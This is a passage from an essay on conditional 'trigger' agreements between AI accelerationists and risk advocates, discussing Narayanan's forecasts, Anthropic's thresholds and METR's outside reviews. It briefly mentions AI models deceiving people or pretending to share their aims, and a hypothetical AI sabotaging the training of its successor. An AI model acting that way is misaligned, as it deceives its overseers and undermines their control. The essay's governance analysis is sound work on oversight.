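Narayanan named an exception to his view in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He and Kapoor had already conceded in their joint text that they were more likely to be wrong if that happened. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations take decades to adapt. Factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity. He could therefore accept METR's finding and keep his forecast about jobs. For his exception to work as a trigger, it would need a numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's doubling, and a policy that he would support once that threshold was met.

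According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had earlier said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. That deadline is less than a month away, and two people could easily disagree about whether today's AI agents qualify. The joint text has a plainer test, whether AI can reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. None of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't do that at the end of 2029.

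These statements are all about how fast AI will advance and spread. An accelerationist who expects and welcomes strong AGI soon could agree with all of them without conceding anything to the risk advocates.

### Making the promise hold

A losing bettor can pay and forget about it, but the losing side of a trigger agreement has to give up a policy it cares about, perhaps for years. That side therefore has a strong reason to prevent an official finding that the event has happened, and the easiest way is to control the test. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six and stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It said that frequent testing had crowded out better testing and that fixed tests could miss new risks. Both reasons may be good, but each change also gave the company more discretion.

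Outside measurement helps with this. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. In November METR disputed Anthropic's interpretation of Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic allowed both reviews and was publicly criticized each time, a risk most companies have not taken.

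The arrangement still depends on Anthropic, which requires a full outside review only when it has itself concluded that a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. The trust that helps to govern Anthropic can also ask for a review. Anthropic could redact what METR published, and METR could say when its conclusions rested on hidden evidence but not what that evidence showed.

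A party can also escape an agreement by redefining the event. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists things that might have triggered a pause if someone had written a commitment in 2020, such as an AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. It argues that AI models have now done or nearly done all of them, and that companies should act as if they had made the commitment. The argument is weaker than it looks because the triggers were chosen after the fact and no accelerationist signed them. This is a good reason for both sides to write and sign the next list now.

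Publicity makes redefinition harder but doesn't prevent it. Because Anthropic logs each change, anyone can see that it revised the research threshold twice between April and July, the second time a week before the date of the models that METR assessed. The company also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding holes in its safeguards. But a company can meet a goal like that without slowing down, so meeting it is little evidence of what the company would do if a promise required it to stop.

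Amodei disputes that Anthropic backs out of its commitments whenever safety requires a sacrifice. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed commitments and caution that he thought the company had abandoned, Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices it had made, including very strict filters on biology, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these were substantial. The filters grew out of a threshold that Anthropic had set in advance. That suggests a trigger can work when the promised action is a serious but manageable burden, and that a promise to stop altogether is the most likely to fail.

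Law could bind companies more firmly than voluntary promises. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that such promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and hoped regulators would turn the best promises into rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that has to publish its thresholds can't abandon them quietly, though it may still be able to choose weak ones.

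A trigger can also be honored exactly as written and still take effect too late. METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July on 5 November, almost four months later. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models. If the pace of progress had doubled, those months brought more progress than seven months at the old pace. Anthropic has told investors that it did not always notice past accelerations promptly and might miss future ones. A late trigger is of little use to risk advocates who expect only one chance with a sufficiently powerful system.

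The usual remedy is an earlier threshold with a smaller consequence. Karnofsky recommended starting safeguards when tests suggest a capability is near. For AI research, one possible measure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Opponents could agree that every leading company must admit outside reviewers once this share reaches 50%. The measure is imperfect because Anthropic calculates it from its own records and because a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. But admitting reviewers is a much smaller burden than a pause, so companies would have less reason to dispute the number.

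No one can sign for a whole movement. If Amodei accepts a restriction, Huang is not bound by it, and a risk advocate who drops a demand can't stop others from making it. A trigger works better between named people who promise only what they can do themselves, such as endorsing a bill, ending a campaign or moving a donation. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team, who wrote the joint text, could agree to one now. Narayanan and Kapoor could promise to back a licensing law if METR finds by the end of 2027 that AI is doing a leading company's research without human help, and the *AI 2027* team could promise to stop calling for a slowdown for two years if METR doesn't. Accelerationists who would welcome automated research would need a different event, such as evaluators catching an AI sabotaging the training of its successor.
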